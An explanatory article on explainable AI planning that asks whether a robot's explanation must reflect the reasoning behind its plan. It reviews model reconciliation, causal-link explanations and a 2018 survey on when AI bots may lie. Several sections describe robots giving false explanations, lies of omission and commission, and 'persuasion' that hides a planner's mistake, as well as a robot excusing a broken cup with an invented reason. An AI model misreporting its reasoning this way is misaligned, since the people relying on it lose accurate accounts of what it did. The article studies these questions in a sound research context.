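# Must a robot's explanation reflect the actual reasoning that produced its plan?

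## What it means to explain a robot's plan

Explainable planning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can justify their plans to people. For example, someone watching a robot may find its sequence of steps odd and ask why it chose them. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) proposed this as a research programme in its own right, when most work on explanation dealt with neural networks. Much of the field concerns how to compute a good answer. A narrower question is whether the reason a robot gives must be the one that produced its plan, or whether a true and convincing reason is enough even if the robot never used it.

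In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) describe two teammates searching one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake. One of them, the searcher, takes a long and convoluted route. The other sees a straightforward path through a door on the left on the building's original map, and asks what the searcher is doing. The searcher knows that several piles of rubble block the shorter routes, but the teammate does not. Mentioning one pile does not help much, because another short route still looks open on the teammate's map. To explain the route, the searcher would have to report every pile over a channel that allows little communication.

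The searcher could send a much shorter message saying that rubble has blocked the door on the left. This would satisfy the teammate, but it is false. The searcher could also say that the left and right blocks of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map. That is accurate, brief and answers the question, but the searcher did not use it while planning. If the searcher were a robot, someone would have to decide in advance which of these messages it may send.

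Researchers call whoever gives an explanation the explainer and whoever receives it the explainee. Here the searcher is the explainer and the teammate is the explainee, and a robot could fill either role.

### Plans, planners and search

A plan, in the technical sense, is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The program that computes it, called a planner, works from a model that lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and every available action. For each action, the model gives preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it), effects (what becomes true or stops being true afterwards) and a cost. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, since otherwise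 it can topple over. To carry a block across a room, its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. Without the tuck, a precondition of the move fails, so the sequence is not a valid plan. A person who does not know about the balance problem will see the tuck as a wasted step.

Let *I* be the initial situation, *G* the goal, and δ the function that gives the situation resulting from a series of actions. A sequence π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is a plan if *G* holds in δ(*I*, π). Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ), and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. These definitions don't refer to how anyone found π.

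*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), an overview of explanation methods for reasoning systems, describes heuristic search as the typical way a planner finds a plan. The program starts from the initial situation, works out which situations the available actions lead to, and repeats this from those situations until it reaches the goal. It chooses where to look next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a situation is from the goal. With four possible moves at every step, there are 4,096 different sequences of six moves and more than a million of ten. A good heuristic lets the program skip most of these sequences, but the program will usually still generate and discard far more possibilities than end up in the plan.

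Deliberation is the reasoning by which an agent actually arrived at its plan. The robot's deliberation is all of this computation, and a human searcher's is whatever went on in that person's head.

### Explaining the search and explaining the plan

Fox and colleagues reject reading out a log of the planner's search as a way to explain its plan, even though the log would be an honest record. Many planners choose actions that reduce the estimated distance to the goal, and they get the estimate from a "relaxed plan", a solution to a simplified version of the problem. Those terms do not suit a person who wants to know about a detour. Putting them in plain language does not help much, because "it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly any step in any plan. Fox and colleagues hold that someone who asks why wants knowledge that they believe the system has and they lack. In the damaged building,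 the teammate needs to know about the rubble and has no use for the order in which a program examined the corridors.

Whether the log is useful depends on who asks for the explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes the developer of the planning algorithm, the designer who writes the model, and the end user, such as a human teammate. Interactive displays of the search tree help the developer debug. For end users, the survey recommends explanations based on the model rather than the algorithm, because one can evaluate a plan's properties without knowing the method that produced it. Anyone with an up-to-date map can check that the detour is the shortest open route, however the planner found it.

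This does not hold for every system or purpose. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes Refinement-Based Planning, which lets users go back through the search to look for flaws and possible changes. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) note in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* that explanations of planned actions usually serve to debug a system or determine liability. An accident investigator will presumably want the actual computation.

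Some robots also reason in terms that a listener can follow. A belief-desire-intention robot acts on explicitly represented beliefs and intentions. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives the example of a home assistant that surprises its user by driving to the dishwasher. A useful explanation names the belief that triggered the move (the dishwasher door is closed) and the intention behind it (to open the door). This explanation also reflects the robot's actual reasoning. A useful explanation is much less likely to do so when the robot's planner searches through thousands of possibilities.

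Fox and colleagues distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why a planner made its decisions. Making sense of a plan means putting the planner's formal output into ordinary language and pointing out how the steps depend on each other. For example, the robot fetches the key now because it has to open a door later. Explaining a decision means saying why the planner chose this plan over another. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) makes the same distinction, between describing how a single plan works and explaining why the planner suggests it.

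A worked example by Fox and colleagues shows the difference. Two rovers have to collect a rock sample, a soil sample and a photograph. The planner assigns the rock sample to Rover0, and a user asks why. "So that it can transmit the rock data later" explains the step, but the plan is so short that the user can already see this. The user more likely wants to know why the planner didn't choose Rover1. To answer that, Fox and colleagues forbid Rover0 to take the sample and run the planner again. The new plan takes about 63 time units, compared with 53 for the original, so they can reply that the mission would take longer.

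They are not fully satisfied, because in the new plan Rover1 does everything and the reply does not explain why. When they require Rover0 to do something, the planner has it drive to the rock and then stop. The reason is in the problem description. Rover0 cannot reach the soil, and only Rover1 has the camera needed for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only task Rover0 can perform.

That is a good answer, and the authors found it by reading the problem description after several more runs. The planner computed the 63-unit plan only because someone had asked, so the comparison with 53 cannot describe how it originally chose Rover0. Both answers are post hoc explanations, a neutral term for explanations constructed after the plan exists, whether or not they match the deliberation. According to the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, most work in explainable planning uses methods that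 do not take into account the algorithm behind the plan. The searcher's remark about the two unconnected blocks therefore resembles the usual output of explanation software for planners.

### Three separate questions

People can easily confuse three questions about such a remark: whether it is true, whether it reports the deliberation, and whether people accept it. One can check whether the two blocks lack a connection by inspecting the building. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reports the deliberation, and checking it requires examining the searcher, or the searcher's software, rather than the building. Acceptance, from here on, means a person's judgement that giving a certain explanation is fine. A person can understand an explanation, believe it and trust the explainer without accepting it in this sense. For example, the teammate might be happy with the remark about the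 blocks, but object after learning that it played no part in the planning.

The answers vary independently. The remark about the blocks is true but low in fidelity. The claim about the door is false, but a teammate who only wants to get on with the search may accept it. If a robot's sensor wrongly registers rubble in a clear corridor, the robot can report exactly what it reasoned from and still tell its teammate something false.

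Fidelity is the hardest of the three to define. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) use the related term soundness for a guarantee that the explanation is the actual reason for the decision. They infer a testable consequence, that the decision should change if the stated condition turns out not to hold. For example, if a system refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces collateral, the system should reverse the refusal.

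In the building example, the lie about the door fails this test because the door is clear and the searcher takes the detour anyway. The remark about the blocks passes, because if they were connected in the upper part of the map, at least one of the routes now under rubble would be open, and a competent planner would take it if it was shorter. The plan depends on the lack of a connection even though the searcher never considered the matter in those terms. Strict fidelity also requires that the stated reason figured in the reasoning, and a designer has to decide whether this extra requirement is worth anything to the listener.

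Acceptance is poor evidence about the other two. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that misleading explanations can satisfy users by telling them what they want to hear, and they advise against systems that learn which explanations make users happy.

### Who raised the question for robots

AI researchers have worked on explanation since the expert systems that gave advice in specialist fields. The question of whether a robot may offer a reason it did not use came from a group of planning researchers around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. Their 2017 paper introduced model reconciliation, in which the robot explains its plan by correcting the listener's picture of the task. The method allowed only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. A year later, Chakraborti and Kambhampati pointed out that without this restriction the robot could explain itself more concisely,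 using statements that are false according to its own model. Chakraborti added that slightly modified versions of his own algorithms had produced every case in the paper. The two presented the cases to 147 people. The conference version, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), brought the problem to an audience concerned with AI and ethics in January 2019.

The question was still open two years later, when Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, a survey from Osaka University, listed untrue explanations among the ethical issues that future research has to settle. They observe that people often present a process that differs from the one they actually went through. They imagine a robot that solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula but, when the user asks how, explains the solution with a figure that is easier to follow. This seems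 acceptable to them because it does no particular harm. They then imagine a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one, and says that the old cup was dirty or that today is the user's birthday. They expect that most people would be furious to find out.

Sakai and Nagai discuss all of these as untrue explanations, but the figure presumably shows a correct solution, and the birthday may be real. Each could be true and still misreport how the robot came to act. Even so, they expect people to tolerate the figure, which helps the user follow the mathematics, and to resent the birthday, which hides a broken cup. This is their guess, and they present no data on it.

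## Four ways an explanation can relate to the reasoning

If the searcher in the damaged building is a robot, it can answer its teammate's question about the detour in four ways. It can list the planner's candidate positions in the order the planner examined them. It can cite facts the planner used, such as where a pile of rubble lies. It can give a true explanation that the planner didn't use, such as that the two blocks have no connection. Or it can say something false that makes the route look right, such as the claim about the door.

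Some explanations mix these. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein) describes Why-Plan, a program that explains a robot's route. The robot plans with a cost that combines distance and crowding. When someone asks about the route, Why-Plan assumes they had the shortest path in mind, computes that path, and scores both routes by both standards. In one simulated case, the robot replied that there might be a somewhat shorter way but that its own was "a lot less crowded". The half of the reply about crowding cites something the planner used. The other half compares the route with a path that Why-Plan computed only for the explanation. This extra work took 4.9 milliseconds on average over 3,327 explanations in a simulated office.

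### The detour in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The teammate's map shows three routes to the robot's destination, of 8, 9 and 10 moves. All three go through the left door and then separate. Since the earthquake, a separate pile of rubble has blocked each route beyond the door. The robot's map includes the piles, and its planner finds the shortest open route, which takes 14 moves through the lower part of the building.

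If the robot reports only the pile on the 8-move route, the teammate will ask why it didn't take the 9-move route. If it adds the second pile, the 10-move route still looks better than the 14-move detour. The detour makes sense only once the robot has named all three piles. "The left door is blocked" and "the two blocks are not connected in the upper part" each rule out all three routes, but the planner worked with individual positions on the map and never computed whether one area connects to another.

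| Answer | True? | Did the planner use it? | Does the 14-move route now look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of the search | Yes | It is the record of the planning | Only if the teammate works through it |
| There is rubble on the 8-move route | Yes | Yes | No, 9 moves still looks possible |
| There is rubble on all three routes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two blocks are not connected in the upper part | Yes | No | Yes |
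| The left door is blocked | No | No | Yes |

The last two answers both lead the teammate to conclude correctly that nobody can cross the upper part of the building, but they differ in what else the teammate will believe. A teammate who thinks the left door is blocked won't look for victims in the space just behind it, which is still within reach.

### Model reconciliation

Model reconciliation gives a precise account of why one pile is too few and three are enough. Let *R* be the robot's model and *H* the human's model, meaning the description of the robot's task that the person believes to hold. Let C(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and C\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The robot starts with a plan that is optimal in its own model:

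C(π, *R*) = C\*(*R*)

In the example both sides are 14. In the teammate's model, the robot's plan also costs 14, but C\*(*H*) is 8, so the plan looks wasteful. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation as a set of changes *E* to the human's model after which the robot's plan is optimal there too:

C(π, *H* + *E*) = C\*(*H* + *E*)

Reporting one pile raises the right-hand side from 8 to 9, and reporting two raises it to 10. Reporting all three raises it to 14, so the equation holds.

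A program can search for *E* because it can write each model as a set of elementary statements. A statement might be that a certain position is clear at the start, that the goal includes a certain fact, or that an action has a certain precondition, effect or cost. Each permitted change to the human's model either adds one statement that is in the robot's model or deletes one that is not, so every change brings the human's model closer to the robot's.

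Several explanations can satisfy the equation, and they differ in length and durability. The robot could state every difference between the two models, which always works but can take a long time. It could instead state only the differences that concern the actions in its plan. This is quick to compute, but it fails in the example because none of the three piles lies on the 14-move route. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that satisfies the equation, which here means the three piles. To find it, the program applies sets of changes to the human's model, smaller sets first, and checks each time whether the robot's plan has become optimal.

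The smallest explanation can fail when the person later learns more. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, illustrate this with a robot whose supervisor asks for a photograph of a swimming pool. The robot justifies a roundabout route by naming two piles of rubble. Later that day the supervisor notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed, and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to add that rubble blocks that path as well. A different pair of facts would have justified the route from the start and still held once the supervisor noticed the collapsed wall. That pair is a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that no further true information about the robot's model can overturn. Here it is the same length as the explanation that failed, but in general it can be longer.

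All of these explanations draw only on facts in the robot's model. This doesn't guarantee fidelity, because a planner may never use some of those facts. For example, a planner might try the lower part of the building first and return the 14-move route without searching behind the left door. The three piles would still justify the route, even though they had no influence on the search. Finding out whether the planner used them requires tests on the robot itself.

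### How the same method produces lies

The equation that defines an explanation contains only the plan, the human's model, and the changes to that model. The robot's model instead limits which changes the program may make. Without that limit, the program could satisfy the equation with one change, "the left door is blocked", instead of three.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati distinguish two kinds of lie that this makes possible. In a lie of omission, the robot denies part of its own model. In the pool example, it tells the supervisor that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. In a lie of commission, the robot makes something up, such as rubble in the doorway. A robot that can also go beyond the vocabulary of the two models can invent more freely. In their example, it reports a Wumpus, a monster from a well-known grid puzzle used to teach AI. The line between omission and commission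 partly depends on how the designer wrote the model. To rule out the door, the robot deletes a statement if the model contains "the door is open", but adds an obstacle if the model records only obstacles.

In the worst case, finding a lie takes more computation than finding a truthful explanation. A truthful explanation is a subset of the differences between the two models, so with three differences there are 2³ = 8 candidates. A program that may lie has to consider any combination of statements from either model. If each model had 20 statements, for example, there could be up to 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. This is little protection in practice, because a program that tries small changes first may find a one-statement lie almost immediately. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe lies of omission as the easiest to compute, when they exist, because the robot only has to remove statements.

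The restriction also protects the listener from bad plans. Suppose a 12-move route was open and the robot's planner missed it. If the robot may say anything, it can justify its 14 moves by falsely reporting rubble on the 12-move route. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this more general procedure persuasion. It takes only the human's model and the robot's decision as input, and the decision no longer has to be the best one in the robot's own model. The lie about the rubble conceals a mistake, whereas the lie about the left door spares the teammate a longer message about a good plan.

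The two authors stress that a robot will not start doing this by accident, since someone has to program it to, but they make one exception. A program that looks for the shortest truthful explanation can deceive the listener without being programmed to. It leaves out details that the planner used, and it leaves some of the listener's false beliefs in place because the plan looks optimal even with those beliefs. The teammate in the building might still think that a corridor elsewhere is open, and might later walk there.

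### Causal links

One ordinary way to explain a plan is to cite its causal links, but such an explanation can be true even if the robot didn't use it to produce the plan. A causal link connects two actions when the earlier one makes a fact true that the later one needs, and nothing in between undoes it. For example, fetching a key lets the robot open a door later.

Some planners build these links while they plan, so a link does report part of their deliberation. If the planner did not build them, a program can infer them from the finished plan. Lindner and Olz describe this procedure in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*. For each precondition of each action, the program finds the nearest earlier action that produced the required fact. It does the same for each part of the goal, working back from the end of the plan. The program needs the plan, the goal and the descriptions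 of the actions, but no record of the search, so two planners that reach the same plan in different ways will get the same explanation.

Several explanation programs turn each causal link into a statement of purpose: the robot does A to achieve a fact that enables B. Lindner and Olz show how this can go wrong. A robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and make sure there is always coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. The robot serves the coke, which empties the fridge, and then refills it. Since refilling requires an empty fridge, there is a causal link from serving to refilling. The resulting explanation is that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge.

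The facts behind this explanation are all correct, since serving empties the fridge, refilling requires an empty fridge, and a full fridge is one of the goals. The mistake is the phrase "in order to". The robot serves the coke because someone wants it, and refills the fridge to repair a side effect. Leaving out the middle step makes the explanation worse, because it then reduces to the claim that serving coke achieves the goal of having coke in the fridge.

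To correct this, Lindner and Olz separate facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. In their counterfactual test, the program negates a fact that holds just before an action and checks whether the robot could then reach the goal without that action, and perhaps without some later ones too. If it could, they call the fact a demander of the action. If there had still been coke in the fridge after serving, the robot would have had nothing left to do, so the empty fridge is a demander of refilling. The corrected explanation is that serving the coke leaves the fridge empty, which requires the robot to refill it.

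The test also finds connections that causal links miss. For example, a robot might pass too close to someone and then apologize. It could have apologized at any time, so the apology has no precondition and no causal link leads to it. But the apology would have been unnecessary without the violation, and the test detects that connection.

This correction requires more computation. A program can infer ordinary causal links quickly even for long plans. Deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and Lindner and Olz expect the effort to grow exponentially with the length of the plan. On a real robot with a three-step plan (ask a person to open the lab door, go through, ask the person to close it), computing the links and their wording took 120 milliseconds.

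Their test does not settle every question of purpose. Suppose the robot has to serve a coffee and a glass of water, and a third goal is for the person to have something to drink. Either action achieves the third goal, and they find nothing in the links to show which one the robot performed for that purpose. There is probably no answer to find, because the planner looked for a sequence of actions that satisfied all three goals and did not need to assign each action to one of them. Lindner and Olz suggest that the robot could state that both actions result in the person having a drink.

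### Deriving abstractions

An abstraction leaves out detail, and a program can derive one after the plan is complete. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues describe a method for answering questions such as "Why did you use Truck 1 instead of Truck 2?" As in Fox and colleagues' rover example, the program adds the requirement to use Truck 2 and plans again. It then removes conditions from both versions of the problem until their best plans are equally good. If removing a bridge's weight limit makes them equally good, the limit is a cause of the difference, and the explanation can cite it.

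Krarup and colleagues measure how well a removal α explains the difference. Let π be the original plan, πᶜ the plan with the added requirement, and π(α) and πᶜ(α) the corresponding plans after the removal. *D* is the absolute difference in cost between two plans.

Convergence = 1 − *D*(π(α), πᶜ(α)) / *D*(π, πᶜ)

Perturbation = *D*(π, π(α)) / cost of π

Convergence is 1 when the removal closes the gap completely. Perturbation measures how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan, so it is 0 if the cost stays the same.

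This method gives a different result from model reconciliation in the damaged building. Suppose the added requirement is to take one of the upper routes through the left door. With all three piles in place, this is impossible. If the program removes only the pile on the 10-move route, the best plan takes 10 moves with or without the requirement. Convergence is 1, and perturbation is (14 − 10)/14, or about 0.29. Removing either of the other piles instead also shortens the robot's route and gives a convergence of 1. Each pile is therefore a full cause of the detour by this measure. But naming just one would not satisfy the teammate, because it takes all three to rule out every alternative the teammate can see.

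Neither method alone yields the sentence about the two blocks, because the planner's model doesn't include the idea of connection between areas. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how to add such ideas afterwards, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The game-playing program plans with a simulator whose states are images or the contents of the game's memory. People supply concepts such as "skull on the left", with examples of situations where each concept applies and where it doesn't. A second program learns to recognise these concepts, then tries actions in many simulated states and records which concepts hold each time. If an action succeeds when a concept is absent, that concept cannot be one of the action's preconditions.

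The second program uses these trials to build a small model in the user's own terms. If the user asks why the character doesn't just walk left, it can answer that the character can move left only if there is no skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull, it can answer that an attack with the skull there costs at least 500, compared with 20 for the whole plan. The planner used none of these concepts. A program could add the concept "connected" for the damaged building in much the same way, by checking after planning whether any open path joins the two blocks in the upper part of the map.

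### Whether people explain plans this way

In a study published at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026, Krarup and colleagues examined whether people use abstractions unprompted. They recruited 20 English-speaking participants online and gave each of them four problems in random order. The problems involved truck deliveries, a satellite taking pictures, house construction, and a rover collecting samples. Participants read a description of each problem and saw the best plan. The researchers then imposed a restriction that either forced a worse plan or made the problem impossible to solve, and asked the participant to explain why. They asked two such questions per problem, which produced 160 explanations.

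Two coders looked for conditions, durations and other features of the problem that participants cited as reasons. They found at least one in 151 explanations (94%) and counted 265 abstractions of 53 kinds. When the researchers removed the corresponding features from the formal version of the problem, 159 removals (60%) closed the gap completely. Of those 159, 127 left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Another 58 removals closed part of the gap. The remaining 48 did not change the gap, so the features removed could not explain it. The researchers had expected most explanations to contain a single abstraction, but only 71 of the 151 did.

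The 94% figure is less striking than it sounds because the study defines an abstraction broadly, as any feature of the problem that a participant mentioned as a reason and that the researchers could remove. One example is "the truck is too heavy for the bridge". It would be difficult to explain why a plan is worse without mentioning any condition or duration. The result supports using such features in explanation software, but it does not show that people would replace a list of blocked positions with a summary such as "the two blocks are not connected".

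The 48 irrelevant abstractions suggest that people explaining someone else's plan can describe it accurately and still miss the cause. In one satellite problem, several participants said that the restricted plan took longer because the satellite had to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. These steps were necessary, but they did not cause the delay because the satellite could do most of that work while it was busy with something else.

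In an earlier study that Sreedharan and colleagues summarise, participants saw both the real map of a building and the map their teammate would see, and explained why a given route was the best. Most of their explanations matched one of the types from model reconciliation. When the researchers asked them to give as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations, the equivalent of naming exactly the three piles.

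In both studies, participants explained plans that someone else had given them, so they had to reconstruct the reasoning instead of reporting their own. The results show what sort of reasons people find natural to give, but not whether people who make their own plans give the reasons they actually used.

### Whether a reconstruction is a kind of lie

Sreedharan and colleagues write that explanations like theirs for Montezuma's Revenge could be considered a form of lie, because the robot communicates a model that it never explicitly used to make its decision. Minimal explanations could also be considered lies by omission, they add, since they may rely on the listener's false beliefs to stay short. They do not try to refute either argument. To simplify the discussion, they reserve the word "lie" for cases where the agent communicates information it knows to be false.

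By this narrower definition, the claim about the door is a lie, but the remark about the two blocks is not. An honest error is not a lie either. If the program that learns to recognise skulls makes a mistake, the robot will say something false without knowing it.

The broader definition has some merit, because a true explanation can still give a teammate the wrong idea of what the robot can do. A teammate who hears that the robot avoided the upper part because the blocks are not connected may conclude that the robot keeps track of which areas connect. The teammate might then tell it to stay out of any area that has only one connection to the rest of the building, an instruction this robot cannot follow.

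But the broader definition would cover much ordinary explanation software. Causal links that a program inferred from a finished plan would count as lies, as would the 63-unit plan that Fox and colleagues computed to justify the choice of rover. The definition would also group a robot that gives its teammate accurate information about the building with one that invents an obstacle.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the explanation is about the building or the robot. "The two blocks are not connected in the upper part, so this is the shortest open route" is a true claim about the building. But "I noticed that the two blocks are not connected, so I went round" misreports what the robot did, and if the robot keeps a record of its planning and can consult it, the sentence is a lie even by the narrower definition. A listener could take "I went round because the two blocks are not connected"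 as either kind of claim.

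## The study that asked people directly

In 2018, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to judge the messages from the damaged building, including the remark about the two blocks, which was true but which the searcher had not used while planning. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks, and paid them $1 each. In this thought experiment, participants imagined searching every location on one floor of the building for victims after the earthquake. They saw a blueprint showing where they and their teammate started, then answered questions about situations that might come up during the search.

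Each participant belonged to one of three groups. In C1, 49 people imagined working with a human teammate and judged what they themselves might tell that teammate. In C2, 50 people judged how a robot behaved towards its human teammate. In C3, 48 people again judged their own imagined behaviour, this time towards a robot teammate.

| Group | People | Explainer | Explainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 49 | Human | Human |
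| C2 | 50 | Robot | Human |
| C3 | 48 | Human | Robot |

Everyone rated seven statements, numbered Q1 to Q7, on a five-point scale from disagreement through neutral to agreement. Q3, Q4 and Q5 are about explanations, and the other four are about steering a teammate by giving false information or blocking a path.

### The three statements about explanations

Participants read about the puzzled teammate and the false message about the left door. They also read that communication is often limited in such situations and that this message would satisfy the teammate. In Q3, they then said whether they agreed that it is "fine to provide this untrue information" because it serves the purpose of the explanation more effectively.

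For Q4, the researchers added that a replay at the end would show what had happened, so the teammate would probably find out. The statement was the same except that it now read "still fine".

Participants then read the remark that the right and left blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. They also read that this was accurate, even though the searcher "may not have reasoned at this level" when making the plan. In Q5, they judged whether it is "still fine to provide this explanation" given that it works, "even though they did not use this information while planning".

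Chakraborti and Kambhampati present their full results in charts and give only some of the values in the text. The table combines the percentages they state with their descriptions.

| Statement | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3: a false explanation | Mostly agreement | Mostly agreement | About 60% positive |
| Q4: the same, but the teammate will probably find out | No longer positive | No longer positive | Still positive |
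| Q5: a true explanation that the planner did not use | More than half positive, 15% opposed | Support 10% higher | Support 20% higher |

The authors don't specify whether the two increases for Q5 are percentage-point or proportional increases over C1. If they are percentage points, support was over 60% in C2 and over 70% in C3. If they are proportional, and support in C1 was only just over half, the figures could be as low as 55% and 60%.

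### People objected less to unused reasons than to false ones

In C1, 15% of the 49 people, or seven or eight, were opposed. At least 25 were positive, so at most 17 were neutral. Most of the group therefore did not object to giving a teammate a reason that had played no part in the planning.

The contrast with the false explanation is clearest in C1 and C2, where the listener is human. There, positive sentiment disappeared at Q4, when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out about the lie, and returned at Q5. The gap is harder to judge in C3. About 60% of participants accepted the false explanation at Q3, and support for the true one was either clearly higher or about the same, depending on how one reads the 20%.

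The study's data allow a more precise comparison. Everyone rated both the false explanation and the true one, so one could count the people who rejected the false one and accepted the true one. These people care whether an explanation is true but not whether the explainer used it. Neither version of the paper reports this number. Someone who disagreed with Q5 might have objected to the unused reason, or might have disagreed with nearly everything in the survey.

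The survey also had no statement giving a reason that was both true and used, such as naming all three piles of rubble. The results suggest that people prefer a true but unused reason to a false one, but they don't show whether people would prefer the reason the robot actually used. If 15% would also have objected to a list of the piles, because it takes too long to send, then the unused reason is no less acceptable than the real one. If nobody would have objected to the list, then some people do care whether the robot used the reason it gives.

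Many people may have preferred the list, since most participants in the map study by Chakraborti and colleagues reported individual piles even when they had to be brief. However, they answered by marking up a map, which made it easier to report piles than to summarise them.

### What the other scenarios add

In the scenario before Q1 and Q2, the searcher doesn't know where the teammate is going next. The searcher can steer the teammate towards the right-hand side, and take the upper half alone, by reporting that an area has already been searched and is clear. Q1 describes this report as untrue. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the tactic belief shaping, because it changes the teammate's beliefs in order to influence what the teammate does.

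Most participants either agreed or disagreed, and the midpoint of their answers fell in the neutral range. The split was similar in all three groups and hardly changed when the teammate was going to find out.

This helps with Q5 because it suggests that participants were reading the statements. People who agree with anything for a dollar would have agreed with Q1 as well. It also makes the 15% more notable, since people were divided over a false report about a searched area, but few objected to a true report about the building's layout, at least in C1.

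In the last scenario, the searcher needs to go through the left door but has no key. The searcher blocks the teammate's path to the right, forcing the teammate to open the left door, and then follows the teammate through. The teammate ends up with a less efficient plan and doesn't know why. At Q6, participants in C1 were ambivalent about this, while support was higher in C2 and reached 60% in C3. Support fell at Q7, where the teammate would find out, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

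Participants read about a downside for the teammate in the path-blocking scenario, but not in the scenario about the false explanation. There they read only that the lie would work and reduce communication. Some of those who accepted the lie at Q3 might have changed their minds if they had also read about the unsearched space behind the door. The remark about the two blocks has no such downside, so describing the consequences more fully would probably have widened the gap between Q3 and Q5.

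The authors also pooled the answers across the scenarios and found two peaks in each group, one positive and one negative. They conclude that people took sides for or against misleading a teammate for the greater good. The pooled data can't quite show this, because the peaks could come either from people with settled views on each side or from the same people approving of some actions and rejecting others. The pool also presumably includes Q5, which is about a true statement. If so, some of the apparent support for misleading a teammate is support for telling the teammate something accurate.

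### How the wording and order may have affected Q5

Participants rated four statements about "untrue information" before they reached Q5. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a single sequence of questions and do not mention varying it. An accurate remark probably looks better straight after a lie than it would alone. Four questions about deception could also have made participants suspicious of whatever came next, which would have lowered support for Q5, but relief seems more likely because the text told them that the remark was accurate.

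Q3 and Q4 also call the message "untrue information", while Q5 calls it "this explanation". Many people will hesitate to agree that providing untrue information is fine, whatever the details. It would have been fairer to give participants the facts about each message first, then ask "Is it fine to tell your teammate that the left door is blocked?" and "Is it fine to tell your teammate that the two blocks are not connected?"

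Two other features of Q5 cannot explain the contrast, because other questions share them. The phrase "still fine" seems to invite agreement, because it assumes that the person agreed before, but it also appears in Q2, Q4 and Q7, and support fell at both Q4 and Q7. Q5 also stipulates that the explanation achieves its purpose, but Q3 and Q4 stipulate the same about the false explanation.

The stipulation limits how far the result applies. Q5 covers both whether the explanation works and whether giving it is fine, so a participant who doubted either could disagree. Those who agreed were approving of an explanation they knew would satisfy the listener, but a real robot's designer doesn't have that guarantee. The teammate might reply that the blocks are connected on the original map and ask what has changed.

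The word "still" creates a different problem, because participants could not tell whether the replay from Q4 still applied. If they assumed it did, they were accepting an unused reason even though the teammate would learn it was unused. That would be a stronger result than if they thought the teammate would never know. The survey asked about these two cases separately for the false message, the false report about the searched area and the blocked path, but not for the unused reason.

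The survey was also inconsistent about whether the searcher had used the remark. In the scenario, the searcher "may not have" reasoned at that level, but in Q5 the searcher "did not" use the information. In their analysis, Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that participants knew "the reasoning engines did not deliberate at this level". A participant who remembered the scenario's weaker wording could have agreed with Q5 assuming that the searcher had probably noticed the missing connection anyway.

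This is a particular risk in C1 and C3, where the searcher is the participant. Someone who looks at a blueprint with the rubble marked on it may see immediately that nobody can cross the upper part, and then find it odd to be told that they did not use this fact. The stipulation is easier to believe about a robot that plans from one position to the next, so C2 is probably the group in which most people accepted it. Support in C2 was higher than in C1, which is some evidence that agreement did not depend on disbelieving the stipulation.

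Even if everyone accepted the stipulation, Q5 would still describe a mild case. The searcher knew about the rubble and planned around it, and the remark about the blocks summarises its effect. The remark leaves out detail but doesn't replace the real reason with an unrelated one. Someone could accept it and still be angry about the birthday excuse in Sakai and Nagai's broken-cup example, so support for Q5 doesn't imply support for every true but unused explanation.

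Q6 asks whether it is fine to provide "this untrue information", but in that scenario the searcher only blocks a path and tells the teammate nothing. The authors seem to have reused the sentence from Q1, which suggests that they did not choose every word of the survey with care. The difference between "may not have" and "did not" may also be accidental.

Even so, people probably object less to an unused reason than to a false one. The drop at Q4 and the recovery at Q5 occurred in both groups with a human listener, and the shared parts of the wording cannot explain this pattern. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the question order and the word "untrue" probably both increased it. Asking separate groups about one message each, in the same neutral words, would remove both problems.

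### The 2018 and 2019 versions

The January 2019 conference paper reports the same survey, with the same seven statements, group sizes and percentages, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The later paper omits the total of 147 and the $1 payment, and in places calls the work a thought experiment where the earlier one calls it a study.

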